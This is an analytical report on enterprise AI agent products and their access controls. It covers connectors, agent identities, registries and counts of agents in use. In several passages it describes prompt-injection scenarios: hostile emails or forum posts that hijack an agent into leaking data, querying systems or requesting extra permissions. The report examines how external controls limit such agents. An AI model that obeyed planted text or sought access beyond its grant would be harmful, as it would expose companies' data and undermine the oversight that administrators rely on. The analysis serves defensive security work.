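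In October, Google's universal Gemini agent was in a closed preview for corporate customers, according to UA.News' *Google launches universal Gemini agent for business*, which cited a report in The Verge. Google planned to offer the agent later on some Workspace plans, according to kv.by.

### Whether Google's two statements conflict

Less than six months earlier, Thomas (2026) had written for Google in *Enabling the agentic enterprise* that "we are officially moving past the era of one-size-fits-all AI" and that companies needed "highly specialized, role-specific tools." Google was adding agents from dozens of partners to a gallery inside the Gemini Enterprise app. A salesperson could use Salesforce's agent to update customer records, an employee could ask Workday's about leave, and a finance team could query data with Oracle's. Employees would browse the gallery and request agents, and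 administrators would approve or refuse the requests.

The two statements are consistent as descriptions of the interface. The April agents all appear in one app, and TechRadar's *The connective tissue between your data, your people, and your goals* (2026) described that month's release as a single interface for a company's agents. Google had also called Gemini Enterprise a "single front door" in 2025, when Kurian presented it with a set of ready-made agents for specialised jobs.

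Google's April post and October announcement differ on where specialised knowledge should sit. In April, Google placed it in separate agents, most of them built by other companies. In October, it put much of that knowledge into skills, which one agent loads when a task calls for them, and announced sets of tools and skills for financial services and legal teams. A company could reasonably ask why it should buy a partner's sales agent if the universal agent can load a sales skill and connect to Salesforce. Google had good reason to praise specialisation in April, when it was recruiting partners with a $750 million fund to support their work on agents, whereas in October it was selling its own agent.

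Whether the conflict extends to access rights depends on how customers set up the new product. According to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026), Kurian wrote that Gemini can serve as a personal assistant, as a member of a team, or in a specific role such as an analyst in the finance department. A company that creates a separate Gemini for each role, with access only to what that role needs, would be running function-specific agents built from the same software. A company that gives every employee a personal Gemini with ten connectors would be much closer to the slogan's universal agent.

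Specialised agents in the April gallery can also have broad access. One recruiting agent works across Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive, and a marketing agent connects to more than 175 data sources. Atlassian's Rovo, also in the gallery, is an assistant that works across a company's tools.

### ChatGPT's connected apps and workspace agents

OpenAI added connectors to ChatGPT's business plans during 2025. In October it introduced company knowledge, a feature that lets ChatGPT combine several connected sources instead of searching one at a time. *ChatGPT now knows what your company knows* (Çıtak, 2025) described it as a link between ChatGPT and a company's internal tools. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* names Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub as sources, and says the feature used a version of GPT-5 trained to look across multiple sources. According to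 OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, and Edu*, the feature can reach only what each user is already allowed to view.

By May 2026, the apps could write to Google Drive, Outlook, Gmail, SharePoint and other tools as well as read from them, according to OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three separate controls for administrators. Role settings determine who may use an app, action control determines what the app can do (where the app supports it), and app permissions determine when ChatGPT has to ask first. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists permission options ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

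These controls offer different degrees of protection. Suppose a company wants its finance team to read mail through ChatGPT but not send it. If the mail app supports action control and the administrator switches off sending, a hijacked session cannot send messages. If the administrator instead requires ChatGPT to ask before sending each message, the session can still send mail, and the company relies on a busy employee to notice a bad request.

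OpenAI has also moved away from copying customers' data. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* that it had retired administrator-managed synced connectors, and told customers to use real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft still offers far more synced connectors than federated ones.

ChatGPT gained function-specific agents in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares. The team explains a routine job in ordinary language and chooses the tools for it. The agents run in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to Slack messages. OpenAI released them as a research preview and has since made them generally available. One of OpenAI's own agents researches potential customers, drafts emails to them and updates the customer database. Another prepares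 journal entries and reconciliations for the month-end close. A third watches Slack, support channels and public forums, and turns complaints into tickets. The third agent is easy to attack because anyone can post an instruction on a public forum, but an attacker gains little if the agent can only write tickets and summaries.

The controls on these agents differ from those on ordinary chats. According to OpenAI, the person who builds a workspace agent sets which app actions it can take and when it must ask for approval. Administrators on the larger plans can still limit which tools and actions each group of users may use. The announcement doesn't specify whose account a shared agent uses to reach those tools. If it used the builder's account, a clerk could use the accounting manager's agent to get figures the clerk isn't allowed to see, which would be the confused deputy problem from the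 first section. If it used the clerk's account, the request would fail.

### Dots and the web browser as a universal connector

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything." Each customer starts with one dot and can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, says that a dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays an example in which a dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

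Nobody will connect more than a small fraction of the 4,000 available apps. But if an employee connects eight and the assistant can read and write in all of them, it has 8 × 7 = 56 routes from one system to another.

The browser may widen a dot's reach more than the apps do. A connector offers a fixed list of functions, some of which an administrator can remove, while a browser can do almost anything a website lets a signed-in person do. Dots can sign in with saved passwords, and in December OpenAI extended this to its own password manager and an outside one (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI says it hides the passwords from the model. This stops a hijacked dot from revealing a password to an attacker, but the dot could still misuse the account after signing in. Employees' dots might be able to reach a payroll service through its website even if the company had never approved a connector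 to it.

When a dot looks for useful work unprompted in the background, OpenAI lets it read from connected apps but not send messages, change content or control a browser. Hostile text it finds this way therefore can't trigger an action immediately, but it could still influence what the dot proposes later, when it has more tools. For that stage, OpenAI has built-in rules on when the dot should ask for approval, and users can add their own.

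OpenAI has widened access to Dots quickly. It first offered them in selected markets to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that they needed a lot of computing power. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and both Business plans, and on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. A company on the Enterprise plan that doesn't want dots now has to turn them off. Employees still have to connect apps or provide logins before their dots can do much.

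In its launch post, OpenAI also offers organisations narrower versions of this general product, called "specialist dots", and describes how to bring them into Microsoft's Agent 365. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began offering selected customers a platform called Frontier for managing agents from any supplier. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that each agent on Frontier has its own identity and permissions.

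### Anthropic's department plugins

Anthropic uses MCP to connect its assistant, Claude, to other systems. A company's administrator enables a connector, and each employee then signs in with her own account, so Claude gets delegated access. In January 2026, Anthropic added Cowork, a mode in which Claude carries out longer tasks on the employee's computer. Claude can read, edit and create files in folders she selects and use her connectors. Microsoft later gave the same name to its own feature for delegated tasks.

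Plugins made Cowork more relevant to whole companies. Anthropic published the first set at the end of January and added more in February for departments such as human resources, engineering, design and finance. A plugin bundles skills, connectors and ready-made commands for a type of work. An employee who installs a finance plugin still uses the same Claude, but it now has instructions for reconciling accounts and links to the systems where the accounts are kept. Companies can write their own plugins and distribute them internally.

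This design gives a company specialised behaviour without a specialised agent. A skill is mostly text and grants no access rights. Instructions for checking invoices will probably help Claude check them better, but they don't let it use any more systems. The connectors in a plugin do. OpenAI, whose plugins also combine skills with apps, tells administrators that installing a plugin and granting access to its apps are separate decisions. A company can therefore give everyone the finance team's instructions but limit access to the finance data to that team.

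In the five-system example from the first section, splitting the work between two agents left eight routes between systems. If an employee instead installs a sales plugin and a finance plugin in one assistant and connects it to the same five systems, there are 20 routes, unless she switches some connectors off for each task. With all five connected, the invoice-checking skill runs in an assistant that can also read emails from strangers.

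A single assistant can follow a job across departments, such as a customer's complaint that leads to a refund, and the company has fewer agents to maintain. Plugins also avoid handoffs between agents, where one can misunderstand another. However, a long list of tools can confuse a model. To reduce this problem, Anthropic uses tool search, which loads a tool's description only when the model searches for that tool.

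### Slackbot and Sana

For years, Slackbot sent reminders and canned replies. Salesforce, which owns Slack, rebuilt it as an AI assistant and released it to customers on Slack's higher-priced plans in January 2026. It answers an employee's questions using the messages and files that the employee can already see. In March, Salesforce announced that Slackbot would also work as an MCP client, which lets it call tools in other systems.

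Slack can therefore be on either side of an MCP connection. When an employee searches Slack through Claude or ChatGPT, Slack only supplies the messages. When Slackbot calls a tool in a project tracker or file store, the employee is working in Slack and the other product supplies the data. Software vendors would prefer to provide the assistant that employees open first, because they can use it to steer employees towards their other products. Employees may stop noticing a vendor that only supplies data.

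Workday sells software for personnel records, pay and finance, which many employees open only to book leave or check a payslip. In 2025 it bought Sana, a Swedish maker of AI assistants, and has presented it as a new front door to work. According to Thomas's list of partners, the Sana Self-Service Agent has more than 300 skills in areas such as pay, time and absence, and can search sources outside Workday. But the agent is also available in Google's Gemini Enterprise app, where an employee would type a question about parental leave and Workday would provide the answer.

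Vendors place their agents in other companies' products because no single assistant is likely to win every customer. Workday would rather have its agent inside Google's app than have Google connect to personnel records without that agent. Salesforce similarly offers agents in both Slack and Google's gallery.

### How data owners restrict rival assistants

An assistant that connects to another company's system is subject to that company's terms. On 29 May 2025, Slack changed the terms for its API to bar outside developers from exporting messages in bulk, using them to train language models, or keeping long-term copies. A synced connector needs such copies for its index.

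Slack also reduced how quickly newly installed commercial apps from outside its marketplace could read message history. These apps could make one request a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, an app can read up to 21,600 messages a day from a channel's history, and would need about 46 days to index a company's million messages. Slack exempted apps that customers built for their own use.

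The companies hurt most commercially were those such as Glean, which sells a search assistant that ranks results from many workplace systems together. Glean could build that ranking when it had its own index. With live queries, it has to work with whatever Slack's search returns and can't compare a Slack message with a document as thoroughly beforehand.

Slack said the change would protect customers' data. The argument has some merit, since keeping a copy of every message in another company's index gives thieves another place to steal them from. But Salesforce was also developing assistants that would compete with those affected, and customers who considered Glean's security adequate could not simply continue as before. Customers own their messages, but in practice Slack decides how other companies' software may retrieve them.

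The restriction still allowed some access. In October 2025, Salesforce and Google announced an integration between Gemini Enterprise and Slack's real-time search interface. Under the same partnership, Salesforce's sales and service agents became available from Gmail and other Workspace programs, and Salesforce's customers could run its agents on Google's models. Each company gained from opening its product to the other. A smaller vendor without popular office software has less to offer in return.

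Terms like Slack's push assistants towards federated access, which is often the safer design. But they also mean that a competitor can cut off a "universal" assistant's access to a system, or make that access slower or more expensive.

### Several "single" assistants in one company

A large company could easily have Copilot through its Microsoft licence, ChatGPT because staff asked for it, Slackbot through its Slack plan and Sana through Workday. Each vendor describes its product as the place where work starts. If employees connect three of these assistants to the same five systems, each assistant can follow all 20 routes from one system to another, which makes 60 combinations of assistant and route. An attacker needs to succeed against only one assistant and can pick the one with the weakest defences. An administrator who discovers that the route from mail to finance is dangerous has to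 close it in all three assistants.

Text can also pass between assistants through a shared Slack channel, as it could between the coding and sales agents in the first section. For example, ChatGPT might post a summary of an outsider's email in a channel that Slackbot later reads. Neither vendor's settings would show the full path from the email to Slackbot.

Logs are split in the same way. OpenAI records app calls in its own compliance system, Google keeps its agents' actions in Google Cloud, and Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and answers in Purview. An investigator tracing how a false discount reached a customer's record may have to match timestamps across all three. Agent 365 and Frontier are each meant to manage agents from different suppliers in one place, but a company that adopts both will have to reconcile two lists of agents.

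## Agents with their own identities and narrower access

The vendors that sell one assistant for every kind of work also sell ways to keep agents separate. Microsoft can give each agent its own account, Google offers agents that join a team under their own names, and Salesforce, Adobe and OpenText sell specialist agents. Separate agents are therefore easy to buy, but it is harder to tell whether the separation improves security, because two accounts can have the same permissions.

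### How an agent gets an identity in Microsoft Entra

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, stores the accounts of a company's employees and issues the tokens that let them and their software into other systems. Entra Agent ID extends this to agents.

Every agent identity starts from a blueprint, the shared template described in the first section. In a company's directory, Microsoft allows a blueprint only to create and remove agent identities. A person creating an agent identity by hand must hold one of three specialist roles or, in some cases, own the blueprint. The rules for creating blueprints can be looser, because a company can choose a setting that lets any of its users create them, according to Entradiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

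Microsoft requires each new agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An owner, who manages credentials and settings, is optional. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee normally becomes the sponsor. A sponsor can also be a group, and in a large group it's possible that nobody will feel responsible.

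A new agent identity starts with limited permissions, such as delegated ones inherited from its blueprint. It can get more through an access package, which is a bundle of permissions. Microsoft lets the agent's owner, its sponsor or the agent itself request a package. A hijacked agent could therefore ask for more access, and the company would have to rely on its approval rules to block the request.

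Entra records the agent's sign-ins under its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, administrators can open a page for each agent that shows its status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-ins. But Microsoft says the Microsoft Graph activity logs, which record what an agent does after signing in, don't separate agents from other kinds of account. They show an agent's request as coming from an application, or from a user if the agent also has a user account. To find out whether a person or an agent deleted a meeting, an investigator has to match the entry against the sign-in logs.

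Administrators, owners and sponsors can all disable an agent's identity, and disabling the blueprint blocks sign-in for every agent made from it. Microsoft's documentation reserves re-enabling an agent for owners in one passage but lists it among the sponsor's powers in another. Software suppliers can publish a blueprint to many customers, and Entradiff notes that disabling such a blueprint globally can break agents at other companies.

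### Separate identities with the same permissions

The company in the first section has five copies of a sales agent, each with its own identity. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, spread evenly over five regions. If each agent can open only its own region's records, an attacker who hijacks one agent can reach the records of 2,000 customers. If every agent can open all the records, hijacking any one of the five gives the attacker all 10,000.

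Microsoft's blueprints make the second arrangement easy to set up. A blueprint can mark some permissions as inheritable. When an administrator grants one of these to the blueprint, every agent made from it in that company receives the permission too. This is sensible for agents that do identical work, since an administrator who sets each agent's permissions by hand will eventually make a mistake. Administrators can also grant permissions to each agent individually, but a company that uses inheritance for convenience may end up with agents that appear under separate names in its log and have effectively the same access rights.

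An agent identity can also hold very powerful permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) found no restriction on the roles an administrator could assign to agents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These included Owner, which gives full control over the resources it covers. Some agents that manage cloud servers may need a role like that. Compass Security also found that an agent's permissions can be set on several objects in Entra, so anyone who checks only the agent's own entry may miss some of them.

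Many agents now get an identity without anyone deciding that they should be separate. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that Microsoft automatically assigns one to each new agent built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. This helps security staff see which agents exist and review their connectors' permissions in the same place as other software. The number of registered agents, which Microsoft (2026) puts at more than 50 million, is therefore weak evidence of how many companies have narrowed their agents' access.

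### What Agent 365 lists and what it can stop

Microsoft's Agent 365 brings these identities into one registry. According to TechCabal's *5 key announcements from Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025), administrators can remove unapproved agents from the registry, set rules on who may create and manage agents, and block agents that behave unsafely. Dashboards show how agents interact with people and systems.

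Much of the enforcement happens in Microsoft's other products. According to Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026), Agent 365 relies on Entra for identity, Defender for attack protection, Purview for rules on data and Intune for managing devices. At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft extended the controls to employees' computers. NEX Panamá reports that Windows can now confine agents in containers and apply Agent 365's policies on each device.

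Microsoft also added spending controls at the event. In a demonstration that TecnoAndroid (2026) describes, administrators traced a recent jump in costs to individual agents and saw which employee to alert. They can also set spending limits and decide which models teams may use. A spending limit could stop an agent stuck in an expensive loop, though it isn't a security control. An unexplained bill may also be the first sign that something is wrong.

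The registry accepts agents from other suppliers, but Microsoft's control over them depends on how they sign in. If an outside agent uses an Entra token to reach the customer database, disabling its identity stops it from getting new tokens. If it uses a separate password issued by the database, it may still have access after its identity is disabled. To be sure of cutting it off, an administrator has to know about the password and revoke it in the database as well.

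### Autopilot: one identity across mail, calendar and Teams

Copilot's Autopilot has its own account but can still reach many systems. It can watch Teams channels, follow up on emails and chase people about meetings, and an employee can tag her own Autopilot as she would a colleague. Hinchcliffe (2026) adds in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that it has its own memory and tools.

The safeguards for Autopilots use Entra Agent ID. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot* reports that each Autopilot has a named person responsible for it and that its actions appear in the log under its own name. It also reports that the IT department can block an Autopilot, and that administrators can limit its permissions and require approval for some actions.

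These measures make Autopilot easier to supervise than a script running under an employee's password, but they don't narrow its access. An agent that can use mail, calendar and Teams has six routes between systems, from each of the three to the other two, whichever account it uses. A stranger's email could lead it to post in a Teams channel, and a confidential remark in that channel could end up in a reply to the stranger. An administrator could remove some of these routes, for instance by letting Autopilot draft emails but not send them. The employee would then have to come back to send them herself, which is partly the kind of work Microsoft is selling Autopilot to avoid.

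Because Autopilot works while the employee is away, she may catch its mistakes later than she would in a chat, where she sees a bad answer within seconds. Hinchcliffe argues that once an assignment continues after the employee closes the app, approvals and exception handling become part of the workflow, and somebody has to check the work the next day. By then the agent may have sent several messages based on its first error.

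Few companies are likely to have much experience with this yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) found that only 76 of the 215 features in Microsoft's announcements were generally available. Autopilot was not among the 76. Using it requires access to Microsoft's early-access programme, an extra licence, or both. Microsoft plans to charge by usage but had not given final prices.

### Google's coworkers and temporary sub-agents

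Google says each of its coworker agents has its own mailbox and can see only what people share with it, whereas the personal assistants in the previous section mostly start with access to everything their employee can open. If the finance team shares one folder of invoices with a coworker agent, the agent can read only that folder, even if the person who asked for its help can open the whole accounting system.

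This is a much better default, because the agent's access grows only when somebody extends it. That access could still build up over time, though. Employees share files with a colleague when a job calls for it, and they rarely remember to stop sharing them afterwards. After a year, a coworker agent that has helped six teams might be able to open folders from all six. Files shared with the whole company are another possible gap. If Google counts the agent as a member of the organisation, the agent could open the misplaced salary spreadsheet from the Copilot section on its first day.

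If the agent's mailbox accepts mail from outside the company, anyone who learns the address can put text in front of the agent. The potential harm depends on what people have shared with the agent and whether it is allowed to send replies.

Google's agent can also start temporary sub-agents, each with a separate identity. Suppose an employee asks for a report on late deliveries. One sub-agent might read the order database while another searches the mail from suppliers. If each has only the permissions its part requires, and only until the work is finished, a malicious email can't make the mail sub-agent query the orders. The email could do so if the sub-agents inherit all the parent agent's permissions, and the separate identities would then only help investigators tell which sub-agent made the query. Semperis' *Understanding Microsoft agent identity platform* describes a similar pattern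 in Entra, where a company can create an agent for one task and then destroy it.

Kurian says Gemini has the same memory, skills and controls throughout Workspace. If sub-agents copy whole emails and order records into that memory, they recombine the data that their permissions kept separate.

### Specialist agents that an assistant can call

Specialist agents from other software companies could provide another kind of separation, since each can work mainly with the system it was built for. Salesforce sells Agentforce for building and running agents, mainly for sales and customer service. Adobe, which makes design and marketing software, and OpenText, which makes document management systems, also offer specialist agents that employees can call from a general assistant. An employee asks her usual assistant for a campaign image or an old contract, and the assistant passes the request to the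 specialist agent.

An assistant may need less access when it calls a specialist agent than when it uses a plugin. With the Salesforce plugin for Copilot, Copilot itself changes the customer record. Hinchcliffe points out that Salesforce still decides which actions the user may take there, while Microsoft governs the emails and chats that Copilot used to decide on the change. If the record turns out wrong, the company will need evidence from both vendors. When an assistant calls an Agentforce agent instead, that Salesforce agent does the work in the customer database, and the assistant may never need to connect to the database.

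Whether the assistant in effect gains the specialist's access depends on the rights the specialist uses and on what it sends back.

**The specialist uses its own rights and returns only an answer.** For example, a sales assistant might ask a finance agent whether a customer has any overdue invoices. The finance agent checks the accounts and answers yes or no, so the assistant never gets access to them. Even so, the assistant could learn a lot by asking repeatedly. If a personnel agent will confirm whether someone earns more than a given amount, each answer can halve the range, and 17 questions are enough to find any salary below $131,072 to the nearest dollar. The specialist should therefore limit how many questions it answers and check who is asking. If it doesn't check who is asking, a clerk can use its rights to learn things she isn't allowed to see, which is the confused deputy problem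 again.

The same holds for actions. If a finance agent pays any invoice the assistant sends it, the assistant effectively has the finance agent's permission to make payments. That access is much narrower if the finance agent pays only invoices that match an approved order.

**The specialist works with the employee's rights.** Entra supports this, and Semperis describes agents that act on behalf of a user. The specialist can then do only what both it and the employee may do. If the assistant also uses delegated access, and the specialist carries out every request and returns the full result, the assistant's reach becomes

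(assistant's connectors ∪ specialist's grants) ∩ employee's rights

The assistant therefore gains whatever access the specialist and the employee share. For example, an assistant might have access to mail and documents, and a specialist to customer records and finance. Used separately, each agent has two routes between its systems. When the finance director from the first section, who has rights to all four systems, uses them together, there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes. When the junior clerk does, there are still two, because the specialist can't open anything for her.

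If a hostile email hijacks the director's session, the result is close to what would happen with one agent that had four connectors, even if the company has two agents from two suppliers.

**The specialist returns raw data into a shared memory.** This arrangement gives the assistant the most lasting access to what it reads. For example, a contracts agent asked for the notice period in one agreement might put the full text of 300 agreements in the memory it shares with the assistant. The assistant can then search all 300 without calling the contracts agent again, so the agent's own checks no longer apply. The copies remain even if an administrator later withdraws the contracts agent's permission. The assistant still can't alter the originals, because having copies doesn't give it permission to write to the source system.

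If several employees share the same memory, the copies may also reach people who aren't allowed to see the agreements. This could happen in Copilot Workspaces if an agent posted whole records there and the workspace showed them to every member. A company can avoid this by having the specialist agent return a link instead of a copy, with the receiving system checking access again whenever someone opens it.

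| What the specialist does | What the assistant can read | What the assistant can change | If the specialist loses its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own rights and returns only an answer | Whatever the answers reveal | Whatever the specialist agrees to do | The assistant learns nothing new |
| Works with the employee's rights | What the specialist and the employee may both read | What both may change | The assistant loses the extra reach |
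| Puts raw data into shared memory | All the copied data, without asking again | Nothing in the original system | The copies remain |

Real products can mix these approaches. A specialist agent that uses its own broad rights and returns raw data has the weaknesses of both. The employee's permissions don't limit what it fetches, and nothing limits what the assistant does with the text afterwards, even though the agents' identities would look separate in Entra.

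### Nadella's argument for limiting authority

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive gives a general reason for controls of this kind (Nadella, 2026). He observes that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but can't do the same with an AI model. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", a point he repeated in his speech at Ignite.

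He proposes that companies treat a model as they would an employee with access to important systems. An honest employee may still make mistakes, or an attacker may steal her password. Security departments have long handled these risks by verifying each employee's identity, limiting her privileges and logging what she does.

Nadella also argues that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model, where it can't change them. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He doesn't accept a model supplier's assurances as a substitute, because the customer is still responsible. He considers using one model to check another worthwhile, but a company that relies on it has one system it can't inspect checking another.

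The head of Microsoft was blunter at Ignite, where he presented an agent that answers people's email. TecnoAndroid quotes him as saying that both alignment and a mechanistic understanding of these models remain elusive, and that by definition one can't trust a technology so powerful. This is a good argument for external limits, because an agent without permission to make payments can't make one, even if nobody understands why it tried.

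But separating authority from intelligence only determines who sets an agent's permissions, not how broad those permissions are. Suppose a forged email leads an Autopilot to try to send a customer list to a stranger. Entra checks whether the agent may read the list and whether it may send mail. If it may do both, the agent sends the list even though the controls worked as designed. The Owner role that Compass Security could assign to an agent is an extreme case, because the check is still outside the model but blocks almost nothing.

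Nadella partly addresses this in his essay. Besides limited privileges, he asks for tamper-proof records and an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. These help when access is broad, if someone notices the problem in time. They would probably be enough for an agent that misfiles documents over several days, but they are much less useful against a single email, which takes a second to send and which the company can't reliably recall.

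Microsoft also has a commercial interest on both sides of Nadella's distinction. Hinchcliffe observes that the company wants to give agents more work and to supply many of the controls on them. It earns more when agents do more, and agents can do more when they have access to more data. Customers' IT departments still decide whether to give agents access to internal documents and messages. They can keep an Autopilot out of the mailbox, but then it can't follow up on emails, one of the main jobs Microsoft advertises for it.

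## Counts of agents, connectors and tools in use

Vendors sell both broad assistants and separate agents, so their product lists can't show which ones customers prefer. Their records of the agents customers register, the licences they buy and the tools they install might show this. Microsoft reports the largest such figure, with more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 registry. But that figure counts a general assistant the same as an agent that reads one folder, and it probably includes many agents that nobody uses.

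### What Microsoft's 50 million agents include

On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies. By late October, Nadella was reporting more than 50 million, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Microsoft repeated that figure at Ignite in November 2026, in a statement that Infobae quotes. Microsoft did not define an agent in its July remarks or in the Ignite statement.

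Microsoft is more precise about the total that administrators see for their own company, which it defines as every agent in the organisation's catalogue, whether Microsoft, a partner or the organisation itself built it. The total includes agents that only their creator uses. The registry also covers what Microsoft calls shadow agents, which employees use without the IT department's approval.

Inactive agents appear to count too. According to Microsoft, administrators can filter the inventory for agents that are inactive, have had no sessions, are blocked or were never activated, and for drafts, though only drafts from Copilot Studio are visible. Microsoft lists no separate status for test agents, so one that was published and forgotten would presumably look like any other agent. If the 50 million is the sum of these company totals, it includes personal agents, idle agents and some abandoned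 experiments. Microsoft hasn't said in its announcements whether it calculates the figure this way.

Such a sum would also count the same product many times, because each company's total includes Microsoft's own agents, such as Researcher. If 50,000 companies each had the same 20 Microsoft agents in their catalogues, those 20 products would add a million to the count.

The growth is also hard to interpret. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the registry automatically collects details from the platforms it supports. A company that already has 3,000 agents can add them all to the total soon after it buys Agent 365, without building any new ones. Microsoft released the product in May, so many of the 40 million agents it reported in July were probably older than the registry. Microsoft's October 2025 figure of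 over 3 million agents, reported by Reworked (2025), covered only agents built by customers, so the two numbers don't show a thirteenfold increase in nine months.

Agent activity may be growing faster than agent registrations. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October results, reports that Purview had audited more than 7.6 billion agent activities, five times as many as a quarter earlier. The number of registered agents rose by just over 30% in the same period, so audited activities per agent nearly quadrupled. Some of that increase could come from customers turning on auditing for agents that were already active. The average was about 150 activities per registered agent, but a small minority of agents could account for nearly all of them.

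Microsoft's use of agents suggests that a few can matter far more than the rest. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the company has hundreds of thousands of agents, and that its administrators use the registry to find those that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. Cowork, which carries out whole tasks across several systems, became the most widely used agent within weeks of its arrival, with 58,000 active users. Microsoft's most popular agent is therefore a general one, even though the number of agents alone would suggest that the company had chosen specialisation.

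### Why the number of agents can't show how much access each has

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and the five systems from the first section: mail, documents, customer records, finance and code. It could arrange its agents in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | Agents in the registry | Systems per agent | Routes between systems, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad personal agent for each employee | 10,000 | 5 | 20 |
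| 10,000 isolated agents, each for one narrow job | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| One broad assistant that all employees share | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The registry shows 10,000 agents whether they are personal or narrow, but an attacker could try 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 combinations of agent and route with the personal agents and none with the narrow ones. The shared assistant is listed once, although each employee may have as much access through it as through a personal agent. A company that replaced its 10,000 personal agents with the shared assistant would report 99.99% fewer agents, possibly without changing anyone's access.

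Delegated access, in which an agent works with a user's rights, would reduce these numbers, since few employees have rights to all five systems. Agent 365 covers both these agents and agents with their own access, according to Microsoft (2026), but the 50 million figure combines them. Separate counts would show how many agents are limited to a user's permissions, but not how many systems each agent can reach.

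### Copilot seats and the customers behind them

The number of paid Copilot seats is better evidence about broad assistants, because each seat gives one employee an assistant that can search her mail, documents, calendar and chats. Microsoft had sold 15 million seats by January 2026, out of 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Copilot usage is rising*. By late July it had sold more than 30 million, which raised the share of Microsoft 365 seats with a paid Copilot licence from about 3% to between 6% and 7%.

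In October, Microsoft said daily users of Copilot had increased by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but neither AlphaSense nor Mint reports a new total for seats.

A seat is a licence, and some employees may never use theirs. In July, Nadella said customers were reaching "high usage" within days instead of months. He defined this as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, but didn't say how many customers had reached that level. An employee counts as active whether she asks Copilot to shorten one email or has it search several systems every day.

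The 50 million agents are pieces of software and the 30 million seats are licences for people, so the two figures don't show that specialised agents are ahead. Comparing activity would be better, and Microsoft has published two figures that roughly allow it. By July, Purview had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions, against the 7.6 billion agent activities in the October summary. This suggests that employees still use Microsoft's AI mostly through Copilot itself. But Microsoft may define an interaction and an activity differently, and the Copilot figure covers the whole period since auditing began, while AlphaSense doesn't give the period for the agent figure.

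Fewer people probably have an assistant that can change records than have a Copilot seat. In July, Microsoft said that thousands of customers were paying for Cowork and actively using it, compared with the tens of thousands that had registered agents. The number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the following quarter, according to AlphaSense. These figures count customers, so they don't show how many employees have Cowork.

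Microsoft IQ lets many agents draw on the same company information. Mint reports that nearly 60,000 customers get business information through it, up 25% in a quarter. This is some evidence that customers are combining the information their agents use, even as the number of agents rises. However, a customer that has connected one agent to one source counts the same as one that has connected everything.

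Other large numbers count what customers could use. Microsoft says Dynamics 365 now offers more than 650,000 actions through MCP, across sales, finance, supply chains, personnel and customer service. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 apps for Dots also counts what is available. For Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini Enterprise, it would be more useful to know how many connectors a typical employee has signed in to and how often one request uses two or more of them. If most employees connect only a calendar, a long list of available connectors has little effect on what a hijacked session could do.

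### Databricks and the growth of multi-agent systems

Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and build AI systems, and can see what they build there. Its 2026 report on agents uses records from more than 20,000 organisations, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. According to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*, the report's main finding is that use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% over four months of 2025. Technology companies were building them at nearly four times the rate of other industries.

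An increase of 327% means that use reached 4.27 times its starting level, growing by about 44% a month. Without the starting level, readers cannot tell whether use rose from 100 systems to 427 or from 100,000 to 427,000. Percentage increases this large are common when a product is new, and they usually fall as the base grows.

Digitalisation World describes multi-agent systems as coordinating work from start to finish and contrasts them with single chatbots, but it doesn't define them exactly. Databricks might count both sub-agents that share one account and sub-agents that each have their own narrow permissions, so the 327% figure could consist mostly of either.

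The sample also leaves out most of what office workers do with assistants. If a company's staff use Copilot all day and its engineers have built two agents on Databricks, only those two agents would appear in the records. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers increasingly divide work among agents, but we can learn little from them about what the rest of the company uses.

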